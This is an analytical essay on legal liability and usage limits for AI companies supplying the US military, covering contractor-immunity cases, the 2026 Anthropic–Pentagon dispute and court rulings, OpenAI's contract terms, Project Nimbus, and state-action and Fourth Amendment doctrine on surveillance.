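In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. The finding would not give the families a court in which to claim compensation, even if everyone accepted it.

Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives that consent for many wrongs by federal employees, so someone injured by a careless postal driver can claim damages. But the Act excludes claims based on officials' use of a "discretionary function", which roughly means a choice that involves policy judgement. It also excludes claims arising from the combatant activities of the armed forces in wartime, and claims arising in a foreign country. Either of these last two exceptions would be enough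 to stop a lawsuit over Minab.

A victim might sue a company instead, since the Act does not cover contractors. Contractors have a defence of their own, however, which comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a Supreme Court case of 1988. A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash because, his father argued, the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required it to open outward. The court reasoned that the government could not be sued for choosing a helicopter's design, and that a lawsuit against the manufacturer over the same choice would get around this immunity. A supplier of military equipment therefore escapes liability for a design defect under state law if it meets three conditions:

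1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

Some courts went further and protected contractors from almost any claim connected with combat. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Relatives sued the government and the companies that had made the ship's air defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both, basing the companies' protection on the combat exception. In a 1996 settlement with Iran, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims' families but did not admit liability.

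The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (22 April 2026) made that broad protection much harder to defend. Fluor, a military contractor, was responsible for supervising an Afghan worker at the Bagram air base. The worker, a Taliban operative, used tools he did not need for his job to build a bomb that killed five people and wounded 17. The Army's investigation found that Fluor's lax supervision was the main contributing factor. Winston Hencely, a soldier permanently disabled by the explosion, sued the company. A lower court dismissed the case, holding that federal law bars such claims whenever a contractor is working under military command in combat, even if the contractor disobeyed its instructions.

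The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it "to do the very thing" the claimant complains about. The combat exception likewise protects the military's own decisions, and nobody in the military had decided to leave the worker unsupervised. The ruling lets Hencely's case continue but does not decide whether Fluor must pay. The *Koohi* court's reasoning about the companies now looks doubtful, although *Hencely* concerned services on a base rather than a weapon.

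Justice Alito's dissent raises a problem that would also occur in a lawsuit about AI. Fluor planned to blame the military, which had let a former Taliban member onto the base, so a jury might have to judge wartime decisions using sensitive documents and commanders' testimony. An AI company sued over a bad target would have the same incentive to argue that an officer should have checked the target. The government could then keep the evidence out of court as a state secret.

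*Hencely* probably changes little for the families in Minab. They would have to show that a company's own fault contributed to the strike, and most of the reported failures were the government's. The government is immune, and the families have no good case against anyone else unless the closed report contains something new about the software.

### Applying *Boyle* to a model that keeps changing

All three of *Boyle*'s conditions are harder to apply to a frontier model than to a helicopter hatch, because the model may change every few weeks.

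A company that sold the department the same model it sells to everyone else would probably fail to show that the government approved precise specifications, because the defence does not generally cover stock products. A contract that asks only for a model to summarise reports resembles the court's example in *Boyle* of a government order for an air conditioner that specifies only its cooling power. The manufacturer can add a safety feature without breaking the contract, and state law can require it to. The company would have a stronger argument if the department's experts examined a version closely and asked for particular behaviour.

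The disputed OpenAI document shows how such a request might matter. If the department had required "minimal refusal rates" and the model then helped with something harmful that the public version would have refused, OpenAI could argue that the government had ordered the feature that caused the harm. A claimant could reply that "minimal" is not a precise specification.

To show conformity, the company needs to know which version was running when the harm occurred, with which filters and instructions. Where the government had to approve every update, as with Claude Gov, there should be records of these details. If a company changes its filters remotely without approval, the model in use may soon differ from the one the government examined, and the company could hardly claim that the government chose those changes.

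Whether a model conforms to its contract can be hard to judge even if the model never changes. Suppose the contract requires it to identify buildings correctly 95% of the time. A model that mistakes a clinic for a barracks may still meet that specification. The company could then ask a court to protect it from liability because the government had accepted that error rate.

The *Boyle* court required warnings because suppliers might otherwise gain by keeping quiet about risks. A developer often discovers faults in a model after supplying it, and each update may introduce others, so one warning at the start of the contract should not cover them all. A general notice that the model can make mistakes should not be enough either, since the government already knows that.

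But the warning condition covers only dangers the supplier knows about. If a developer never learns how its model fails on an air-gapped network, the condition doesn't require it to warn about those failures, and *Boyle* gives it no incentive to look for them.

*Boyle* might not even apply to a managed service. The majority in *Hencely* pointed out that *Boyle* concerned the purchase of equipment, while Fluor was performing services. A company that supplies a model and then runs it provides both a product and a service. For the service, it might have to rely on *Yearsley*, a 1940 case in which a builder's dikes on the Missouri River had washed away a landowner's property. The builder was not liable because it had done what the government validly authorised. An AI company could use that argument for an update that the department ordered, but not easily for one that the company made on its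 own initiative.

In general, a supplier gets more protection from liability as the government takes more control of the model. This is fair to the company, which should not have to pay for choices it did not make. But the victim may get no compensation, because the government made those choices and is immune.

### Does command responsibility settle the matter?

In terms of role responsibility, commanders already answer for whatever their forces do, with or without AI. A commander decides how fast to strike, how much checking is enough and whether to use a tool at all. No supplier can take over those duties, and the commander still has them when many people contribute to a decision.

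The legal doctrine of command responsibility is narrower than this. It makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew about the crimes, or on some versions should have known, and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine applies only if there was a crime, and an honest mistake about a target is usually not one. The UN mission's statement that the failure to update the targeting database "went beyond mere negligence" matters because some international courts have treated recklessness towards civilians as enough for a war crime, while ordinary carelessness is not enough.

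The chain of command can produce a public explanation and some penalties, as it did after a US gunship killed 42 people in October 2015 at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières. The military published a redacted investigation within seven months and disciplined 16 people, but brought no criminal charges. It said the attack was not a war crime because the crew had not known they were firing on a hospital. In the Minab case, the chain of command had not publicly produced an explanation or any penalties after almost nine months.

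Some mistakes are also hard for a commander to prevent. Central Command relied on another agency's database, and it would have no access to a developer's confidential test results. If a hidden fault in a model caused a death, blaming only the commander would punish a senior officer for a failure they had little power to prevent. Nor does making commanders responsible hold them accountable if their own headquarters can delay the findings, as lawmakers say happened here.

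### A defined share for suppliers

Another proposal would make suppliers carry a defined share of the liability. Developers know their models best and can often correct a fault more cheaply than anyone else. A company that may have to pay for harm also has a reason to test its products and report bad results.

The main objection is that suppliers often cannot see how the military uses their models. Anthropic could not have stopped a dangerous request that it never saw. Liability also costs money, and the government would pay part of it through higher prices. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were set to reconsider risk and contract pricing after *Hencely*. Small firms that could not get insurance might stop selling to the government. Still, if every company demands immunity before supplying a model for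 choosing targets, the department should find out why.

It would be better to tie a supplier's liability to what it controls, such as known faults that it did not report and updates that it installed without approval. A fixed percentage would be a poor way to set the share, because a supplier that owed 10% of every claim would pay for an old database entry that it had never seen, but would pay far too little for a fault that it had concealed. Under a rule based on control, neither Palantir nor Anthropic would owe anything for Minab, on the public evidence.

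Victims would still have to prove fault, often with evidence they cannot see. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons tests. In 1984 it made the government the only defendant in lawsuits over the work of contractors that had helped run the tests. Appeals courts then dismissed the main lawsuits because the tests were a "discretionary function", a type of government decision exempt from such suits. In 1990 Congress created a fund that paid $50,000 each to people who had lived downwind of the tests and developed certain cancers, without requiring them to prove fault. A similar fund could compensate a family in Minab without a trial, but someone else would have to establish who ignored the warnings.

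## Who sets the limits on use

Limits on use rule out some tasks in advance, while lawsuits and compensation funds deal with harm that has already happened. In 2026 the Department of Defense and Anthropic fought publicly over who may set these limits.

### Laws, contract terms and model behaviour

The law binds a government whichever supplier it uses. It includes the constitution, statutes, and executive orders and directives, which the executive branch can rewrite itself. A contract term is an agreement between the government and one supplier, such as the rule that the department would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. There are also technical limits, since a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, and filters can block requests or answers while the system runs.

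| Limit | Who can change it | Who can check that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | Courts, congressional committees and inspectors, if they learn of the use |
| Executive order or department directive | The president or the department | Mainly the executive branch's own lawyers and inspectors |
| Contract term | The government and the supplier together, often without telling the public | The government, and the supplier if it can see how the model is used |
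| Trained behaviour | The developer, in a new version that the government may decline to install | Anyone who can run the model, though nobody can test every request |
| Filter | Whoever controls the filter | Whoever can read its logs |

The limits in a contract and the limits trained into a model do not always match. The contract banned some uses of Claude Gov that Anthropic could not block, while the commercial Claude refused some requests that Anthropic was willing to allow. An "any lawful use" clause removes the supplier's contractual bans and lets the government use a model for anything the law permits. A model trained to refuse a task may still refuse it, which is why the disputed phrase "minimal refusal rates" in the OpenAI document attracted so much attention.

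### The argument for "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth issued a strategy memorandum on AI. It requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", according to an extract in R Street's *Tech leader*. The memorandum gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) explained that AI would then have to meet only the legal standard the department applies to force in general, not a higher one specific to AI. *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Lee, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reported that the department had not published the contract language by early February.

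The argument for this policy is about democracy as much as military convenience:

1. Decisions about force and surveillance should belong to people who answer to voters.
2. A supplier that can forbid a lawful use makes part of that decision.
3. Suppliers do not answer to voters.
4. Suppliers should therefore not restrict lawful uses.

The worry that a supplier could block a military operation is realistic. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his company's Starlink satellite internet near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, feared something similar from Anthropic. He said in a court declaration that its leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. An officer under attack could not wait for such a call. However, the US District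 Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in military decisions beyond the limits in its usage policy.

The second step is weaker than it looks, because a company that declines to supply a service does not forbid the government to act. The government can use another supplier or do the work without AI. This objection was not very convincing in early 2026, when the department depended on Claude for much of its classified work. It becomes more convincing with each new supplier, so the department has weakened its own argument by signing agreements with eight companies.

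A more serious objection is that officials often decide in secret what is lawful. Voters cannot hold officials to the law without knowing how they interpret it. Laperruque points out that the executive branch has never published its legal reasoning for buying commercial data about Americans, despite years of questions from members of Congress. He also cites the Justice Department memos of 2001 that approved dragnet surveillance and torture. Government staff treated the memos as law for years before the government withdrew them. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the officials who want to use a model also decide, at least at first, whether the use is legal.

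A company has no better claim than the department to interpret the law, and most of its lawyers could not read the classified facts. Those are reasons to take the question to a court or to Congress, but the department's policy does neither.

A June 2026 presidential memorandum on national security bans the use of advanced AI for unauthorised or unlawful surveillance of US citizens, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The ban offers little reassurance in disputes over surveillance that officials consider lawful. The memorandum also puts more pressure on suppliers. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* describes an instruction to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

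### The suppliers' argument

Anthropic was willing to drop most of its restrictions. By January 2026 its terms allowed the department to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The company refused to give up two bans, one on the mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could identify a target and launch a strike without a person deciding. It defended the bans on grounds of reliability, conscience and gaps in the law.

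The reliability argument is that a developer knows best how its model fails. In an email on 15 January, Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. Amodei thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and a mistake could kill people.

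But the department tests models too, and it knows more than Anthropic about the alternatives. A commander may reasonably use an imperfect system if tired soldiers would make more mistakes. Doubts about reliability therefore give a supplier good reason to share its test results and warn the customer, but weaker reason to ban a use permanently. Amodei partly accepted this when he referred to what "today's technology" can do. If a supplier limits a use because its model is unreliable, it should also say what test the model must pass for the limit to be lifted.

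Anthropic also argued from conscience, saying that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Most people accept that a company may turn down work it considers wrong. But the same freedom protected Musk's decision about Crimea, and would protect a supplier that refused to help defend an ally because its owner admired the attacker. Anyone who defends a supplier's right to refuse has to accept refusals they dislike. This objection is strongest against a company that changes its mind during an operation, and much weaker against one that refuses before it signs, when the government still has time to find another supplier.

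The third ground was Anthropic's belief that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Agencies could always collect more records than their analysts could read, and this limit protected people even where no statute did. A model that can read all the records removes that protection, even if the law stays the same.

This is Anthropic's best argument, because the department's position assumes that the law already sets roughly the right limits. But of Anthropic's arguments, it also gives a company the most political power. Anthropic was proposing to fill a gap in public law with a private contract, which would bind only one supplier's customers and could end if the company got new managers or needed money.

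### From the first demand to the blacklist

The department first asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" in autumn 2025, while the two were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. From December, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. The January memorandum made the demand a policy for every supplier.

At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to justify together, because the label implies that Claude is dangerous, while using the Act implies that the government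 needs it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Agencies such as the Department of Defense had up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed a formal determination on 3 March. The next morning, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft of the contract.

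In a four-page memo justifying the determination, Michael cited Anthropic's terms, its alleged wish to approve operations and its "increasingly hostile" behaviour in the press. He also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during an active military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the media reported that the company had asked Palantir about Claude's part in the capture of Venezuela's president. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Before the department acted, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to that use.

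The government's lawyers later defended a much narrower restriction than the one Hegseth had announced. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they conceded that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department. Under one of the two designations, a contractor could even use it as a tool to write software for a military system.

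### Two designations and two rulings

The department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each label in a different court. News reports often treat the two cases as one, which makes it look as if one court overruled the other.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A power that Congress created for the Department of Defense after becoming concerned about attacks on its systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers federal agencies generally |
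| Risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate an information technology product |
| Court | US District Court for the Northern District of California | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Later steps | Ruling still in effect in late September; the government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

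The California court held that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a risk. It also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The court permanently barred the government from enforcing the measures, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. It did not require the department to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms, and it noted that both sides agreed the department could choose its supplier.

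In the other case, the D.C. Circuit interpreted a broader definition. Judge Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. The definition, he wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using an old version forever.

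That answer is correct, but it applies to every developer. The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Anthropic stood out because it refused to accept a contract term, and the majority relied on that refusal when it rejected the company's free speech claim. Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought the statute covered only deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between agreeing to the secretary's demands and being called a threat to national security.

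The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of section 3252, so the rulings are compatible on the statutes. They do conflict on the government's motive. One explanation that fits the evidence is that the department dropped Anthropic because of its refusal, and the government went much further because it was angry at the company's public criticism. The department could have let the contract end and bought another model without threatening Anthropic's business with every other defence contractor.

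In practice the September ruling matters more to the department, because the section 4713 designation is enough to keep Claude out of its systems. The ruling also matters to other suppliers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, complained about the uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Anthropic similarly argues in its petition for rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

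The petition asks either the same three judges or the full court to hear the case again. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. His evidence is three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. Three cases are too few for a reliable forecast, and a rehearing would not guarantee that Anthropic wins.

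### The National Security Agency and Mythos

While the Department of Defense was removing Claude, part of it reportedly began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Anthropic announced on 7 April, after briefing senior officials, that it would offer Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. The California court cites news reports from around mid-April that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun deploying it. The section 4713 designation was in force at the time because the D.C. Circuit had refused on 8 April to suspend it.

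The court thought such collaboration inconsistent with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its software. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because an agency that uses a model to look for flaws in software can check the results and lose little if the model stops working, whereas an army that relies on a model in combat might lose a great deal. Both laws allow an exclusion only if "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available, and the reports are better evidence on that question. If the agency could use Mythos safely for some work, the department might have kept Claude for office tasks and removed it from combat systems. The D.C. Circuit, however, accepted that the secretary could exclude Anthropic entirely to avoid the delay and expense of examining every use.

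### What OpenAI's terms permit

OpenAI announced an agreement on 27 February, within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. The account it published the next day listed three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The first two look like the limits over which Anthropic had just lost its contract. OpenAI said its agreement offered better guarantees than that of Anthropic, its competitor, while Anthropic's Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal message.

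The published wording explains how the department could accept the red lines. The February text on surveillance largely repeats existing law. It requires the department to follow existing laws and directives when it handles private information and, consistent with those authorities, bars "unconstrained monitoring" of information about US persons (mainly citizens and permanent residents). The weapons clause works similarly, barring the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department's main directive on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not ban them, and the June memorandum ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days. OpenAI says its contract fixes the rules as they stood at signing. If the full text confirms this, the department could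 not loosen the limit just by rewriting the directive.

On 2 March OpenAI announced stronger language on surveillance. It bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and from "deliberate" tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from companies.

Suppose a military headquarters buys a year of location records from phone apps through a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information. Some of the phones belong to Americans. The law is unsettled on whether the government needs a warrant to buy such records, but the government's lawyers say it does not. The table shows three requests to a model and what might happen to each.

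| Request | OpenAI's February wording | OpenAI's March wording | Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the phones that visited a foreign naval base | Allowed for a foreign intelligence purpose | Allowed, because nobody set out to track Americans | Probably allowed |
| Show everywhere one named American's phone has been | Allowed if officials can state a foreign intelligence purpose and the law permits it | Apparently barred as deliberate tracking | Unclear, because one person is not a mass |
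| Rank the residents of an American city by how likely they are to join a protest | Hard to justify without a foreign intelligence purpose | Apparently barred as deliberate monitoring | Barred |

As written, OpenAI's March wording is stricter than Anthropic's ban in one respect, because it protects individuals as well as large groups. Its main gap is in the first row. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were American, the military would have location data on nearly a million Americans without having "deliberately" tracked any of them.

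He also worries about the other two rows, because the government has long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already has. OpenAI's wording includes the "use" of purchased data, which makes that reading harder to defend. But the published terms don't define "tracking" or "monitoring", and the department could adopt a narrow definition in a classified legal opinion. It might then tell OpenAI that a request the company's filters would normally block breaks no rule. OpenAI's right to end the contract would help only if the company was willing to act on its own reading of the terms.

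### Project Nimbus

Some governments want a supplier to give up even the right to cut off service. In 2021 Israel chose Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to provide cloud computing to its ministries and other public bodies, including the armed forces. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in October 2025 that the contract forbids the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their standard terms of service. A company that did so would risk financial penalties and a lawsuit. Google has said that the ministries agree to follow its terms. That appears to conflict with the reported clause, but the full contract is not public.

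A government has good reason to want such a clause. If its tax offices and hospitals run on two companies' servers, it cannot risk losing service because of a boycott campaign or a change of management. But a supplier that has accepted the clause can do very little if it later learns that the government is using the service for something the supplier considers wrong.

When Microsoft learned about Unit 8200's recordings, its ordinary terms let it disable the services in question. Google and Amazon, if the reports are right, would have had to break their Nimbus contract to do the same. Microsoft had also bid for Nimbus but lost, reportedly in part because it would not accept some of Israel's demands. An "any lawful use" clause covers what the customer may do and does not necessarily prevent the supplier from withdrawing, which depends on a separate clause.

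### Leaving it to the legislature

Laperruque argues that public debate should settle these questions, not "opaque contract provisions" that companies and officials negotiate. On this view, neither Hegseth nor Amodei should decide how far the military may watch Americans. A statute would bind the department whichever model it bought and would survive a change of defence secretary or chief executive, and citizens could read it. It would also address both sides' best arguments, because elected legislators would set the limits and could close the gaps that worried Anthropic.

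Congress has occasionally done something like this. Its 2025 defence act includes a statement of policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. But Congress often leaves the question to the department. Lee and colleagues note that the 2026 act requires a team to develop frameworks for buying AI that complies with ethical principles. They read the January memorandum as a sign that the department may favour speed and fewer constraints when it carries out such duties.

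The main difficulty is that Congress can take years to pass a bill. Until it does, an "any lawful use" standard permits whatever Congress has not yet thought to forbid, and a supplier's ban forbids some uses that Congress might have allowed. A ban that is too strict is easier to correct than a law that is too loose, because the department has good reason to buy another model or ask Congress to override the ban, whereas people under surveillance may never find out that they are being watched.

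This is a reason to let suppliers keep a few limits for now, provided they state them publicly before signing and do not add new ones during an operation. The department could still buy elsewhere, but it should not be allowed to threaten a company's other business for refusing, because that would give other suppliers a strong reason to stay quiet about uses that Congress ought to hear about.

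## When a company acts for the state

The US Constitution limits surveillance regardless of what Congress or a supplier decides. It forbids unreasonable searches and protects free speech, and officials cannot waive those limits in a contract. But it mostly restrains governments, so a newspaper can refuse to print opinions it dislikes, and an app can record where its users go, without breaching the First or Fourth Amendment.

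These limits apply to a company only when its conduct counts as state action, meaning a court treats that conduct as the government's own. Courts judge each act separately, so a company can be a state actor in one part of its work and an ordinary business in the rest. The rule leaves private people free to run their own affairs, but it also gives officials a reason to have a company do what they are not allowed to do themselves.

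Courts have no single formula, but they usually apply three tests:

- Public function: does the company do something that governments have traditionally and exclusively done? In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a private doctor treating prisoners under contract was a state actor. The state owed the prisoners medical care, and they could not go elsewhere for it.
- Compulsion: did the government force the company to act, or encourage it so strongly that the choice was really the government's? In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), New York required nursing homes to give suitable care, but the court found no state action when homes transferred patients, because the doctors decided whom to move.
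- Joint action: did the company and officials act together? In *Lugar v. Edmondson Oil* (1982), the court held that a supplier became a state actor when it used a county sheriff to seize a debtor's property.

A company does not act for the state merely by selling to it. In *Ciraci, et al. v. J.M. Smucker Company* (2023), four employees sued a jam maker that had refused them religious exemptions from a Covid vaccine mandate. The company supplied the government, and a presidential order required it to have its staff vaccinated. Chief Judge Sutton still found no state action, because the order left the company to decide who qualified for an exemption. He added that a lawsuit against the government over its mandate would have been a different case.

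### The argument for including AI suppliers

*AI Systems as State Actors* (Crawford and Schultz, 2019) argues that companies supplying AI for government decisions should sometimes count as state actors. In one example, Houston's school district used a private company's software to rate teachers. Nobody at the district could explain the ratings, because the company kept its method as a trade secret. A court could order the district to stop using the software, but the district could not correct it.

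Crawford and Schultz's argument depends on whether a company supplies a tool or a judgement. A company that sells a prison an X-ray machine leaves the medical judgement to the staff, whereas the doctor in *West* supplied it. They think software that scores a family's risk of child abuse is more like the doctor, because it supplies the reasoning behind what officials do. They think the case for calling a supplier a state actor is strongest when the government cannot fix the system, no other law covers the supplier, or the supplier holds the evidence. As a defendant, the supplier would have to give the court that evidence, though it could ask the judge to protect its trade secrets.

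One example is Michigan's unemployment agency, which began using a system called MiDAS in 2013. FAST Enterprises built the system, and CSG Government Solutions managed the project. If a claimant did not return a questionnaire, the software could treat this as fraud. It also spread earnings evenly over time, so it recorded one claimant as earning exactly $733.45 every week for three months. People the agency had accused alleged that more than 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. In August 2015 the agency stopped making fraud findings automatically.

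Some of these people sued the companies and officials under section 1983, a federal law that covers constitutional violations by people acting with state authority. The companies replied that they were not state actors, and FAST added that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. In the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, Judge David Lawson rejected both arguments. He let the main claims against the companies continue but did not hold them liable.

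One objection to the proposal, supported by the later history of the case, is that a supplier could have to pay damages for a policy while the officials who adopted it do not. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) records that the agency's supervisors won on appeal because the claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law. A private company cannot use that defence, although it can argue that it relied in good faith on the law as it then stood. This is almost the reverse of *Boyle*, which protects a supplier that followed the government's precise specifications. The result is less unfair when the supplier helped make the policy, as CSG did by recommending that the agency spread earnings over time.

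Crawford and Schultz also exempt general-purpose AI, in a footnote. This would cover an ordinary frontier model, which can both summarise reports and rank suspects. It might not cover a version a developer had adapted for one agency's decisions, such as the "Mission Models" in the disputed OpenAI document. Even with this exemption, the courts may not go as far as Crawford and Schultz, because they count very few tasks as exclusively governmental.

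The proposal would also do little for people harmed by a federal programme, because section 1983 does not generally cover federal action. The Supreme Court has allowed some damages suits against individual federal officers, but as Midpage's *David Ciraci v. J.M. Smucker Company* (2023) notes, the Court declined in 2001 to extend them to private corporations. Calling OpenAI a state actor would therefore not let someone collect damages from it for a constitutional violation in a military programme. It might still help a person get a court order to stop the conduct, or keep evidence out of a criminal trial.

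### A host, an engineer and a volunteer

Suppose a cloud firm hosts a model that an intelligence agency uses to search Americans' messages. The agency's search is government conduct, but the firm's hosting probably is not. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019, Justia), the Supreme Court held that a nonprofit running New York's public access television channels was not a state actor, even though the city had chosen it. The court compared this choice to a government licence, contract or monopoly, none of which is enough by itself to make a private body a state actor. The firm's work could count as government conduct if its cleared staff ran the searches. The court also noted that the city had no property interest in the channels, so a firm that operated a government-owned model might find it harder to argue that it was not a state actor.

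If the developer's embedded engineer decides with agency staff which messages the model should flag, tests the results and adjusts the instructions, this looks like joint action. In an earlier, December 2020 ruling in the Michigan case, the Eastern District of Michigan said that advice alone might not have connected CSG to the injuries. But CSG had also managed the project on site and mentored the agency's staff, which the judge called active management and supervision. The court was deciding only whether the claimants could bring the case, which requires less than proving liability. Still, an engineer who helps choose what a surveillance system looks for is closer to the harmful act than CSG was, unlike one who repairs the login page.

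The third company gives its users' data to the government without being asked. The Fourth Amendment does not cover a search that a private company makes for its own reasons. In a 1984 case, FedEx employees opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents could look again at what the employees had already seen.

That rule is harder to apply when a company's software flags a message that no employee has read. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether police then need a warrant to open an image, even when the software has matched it to a known illegal file. An AI classifier's estimate of what a conversation means is less certain than a file match, which strengthens the argument for a warrant.

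A company may also volunteer because officials have pressed it to. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that drug tests by private railways could count as government searches, partly because federal rules encouraged them. Informal pressure is harder to prove. In 2024 the court rejected a lawsuit over officials' requests that social media companies remove posts, because the people suing could not adequately trace the removals to those requests. An AI company that wants to keep its defence contracts may comply without an explicit threat, so the evidence of pressure could be even weaker.

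### Buying what officials would need a warrant to take

When an agency buys data, the agency itself is acting, so nobody has to show that the seller is a state actor. The dispute is over whether the purchase is a search.

The data often comes from an app that has permission to use a phone's location. The app's maker or an advertising firm passes the location and an identifying number for the phone to a data broker, which sells access to the government. A 1986 statute restricts what phone and internet companies may voluntarily give the government, but it lets them give some customer records to private buyers. Many app makers fall outside the statute.

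In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally needed a warrant to get a suspect's past locations from a phone company. It went further on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, holding by six votes to three that police had conducted a search when they obtained location data from Google. The police, who were investigating a bank robbery, had used a geofence warrant, which asks a company to identify phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. According to the court, Google eventually identified three users, including Okello Chatrie.

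The majority's reasoning can be argued either way when an agency buys location records. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) quotes Justice Kagan's opinion that police intrude on a protected interest when they "demand" the records. An agency that pays a willing seller has not demanded anything. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes another passage, in which she rejects the idea that people, "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", share private information with companies, and that the companies can then freely pass it to the government. That reasoning is as relevant to a sale as to a demand. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the court did not settle when a user has "truly shared" data, or what consent a company needs.

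Before *Chatrie*, most government bodies that had considered the question thought they could buy the data without a warrant (Tokson, *Government Purchases of Private Data*, 2024). The FBI told the Senate in March 2026 that it was still buying location data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). Criminal Legal News describes federal agencies using advertising data to do the equivalent of a geofence search without a warrant.

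Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* recounts an interview in which Laperruque compares this to police who have no warrant and pay a landlord $100 for a spare key. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that a landlord cannot consent to a search of a tenant's home. The comparison is less exact when a user has agreed to let an app sell location data, though few people who tap "allow" to get a weather forecast expect the FBI to get their location.

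The government's best argument is that advertisers and foreign spies can buy the same records, so banning only American agencies from buying them would not protect anyone's privacy from the other buyers. But the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people, which is a good reason to limit it more strictly. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict government purchases of such records, but the Senate never voted on it.

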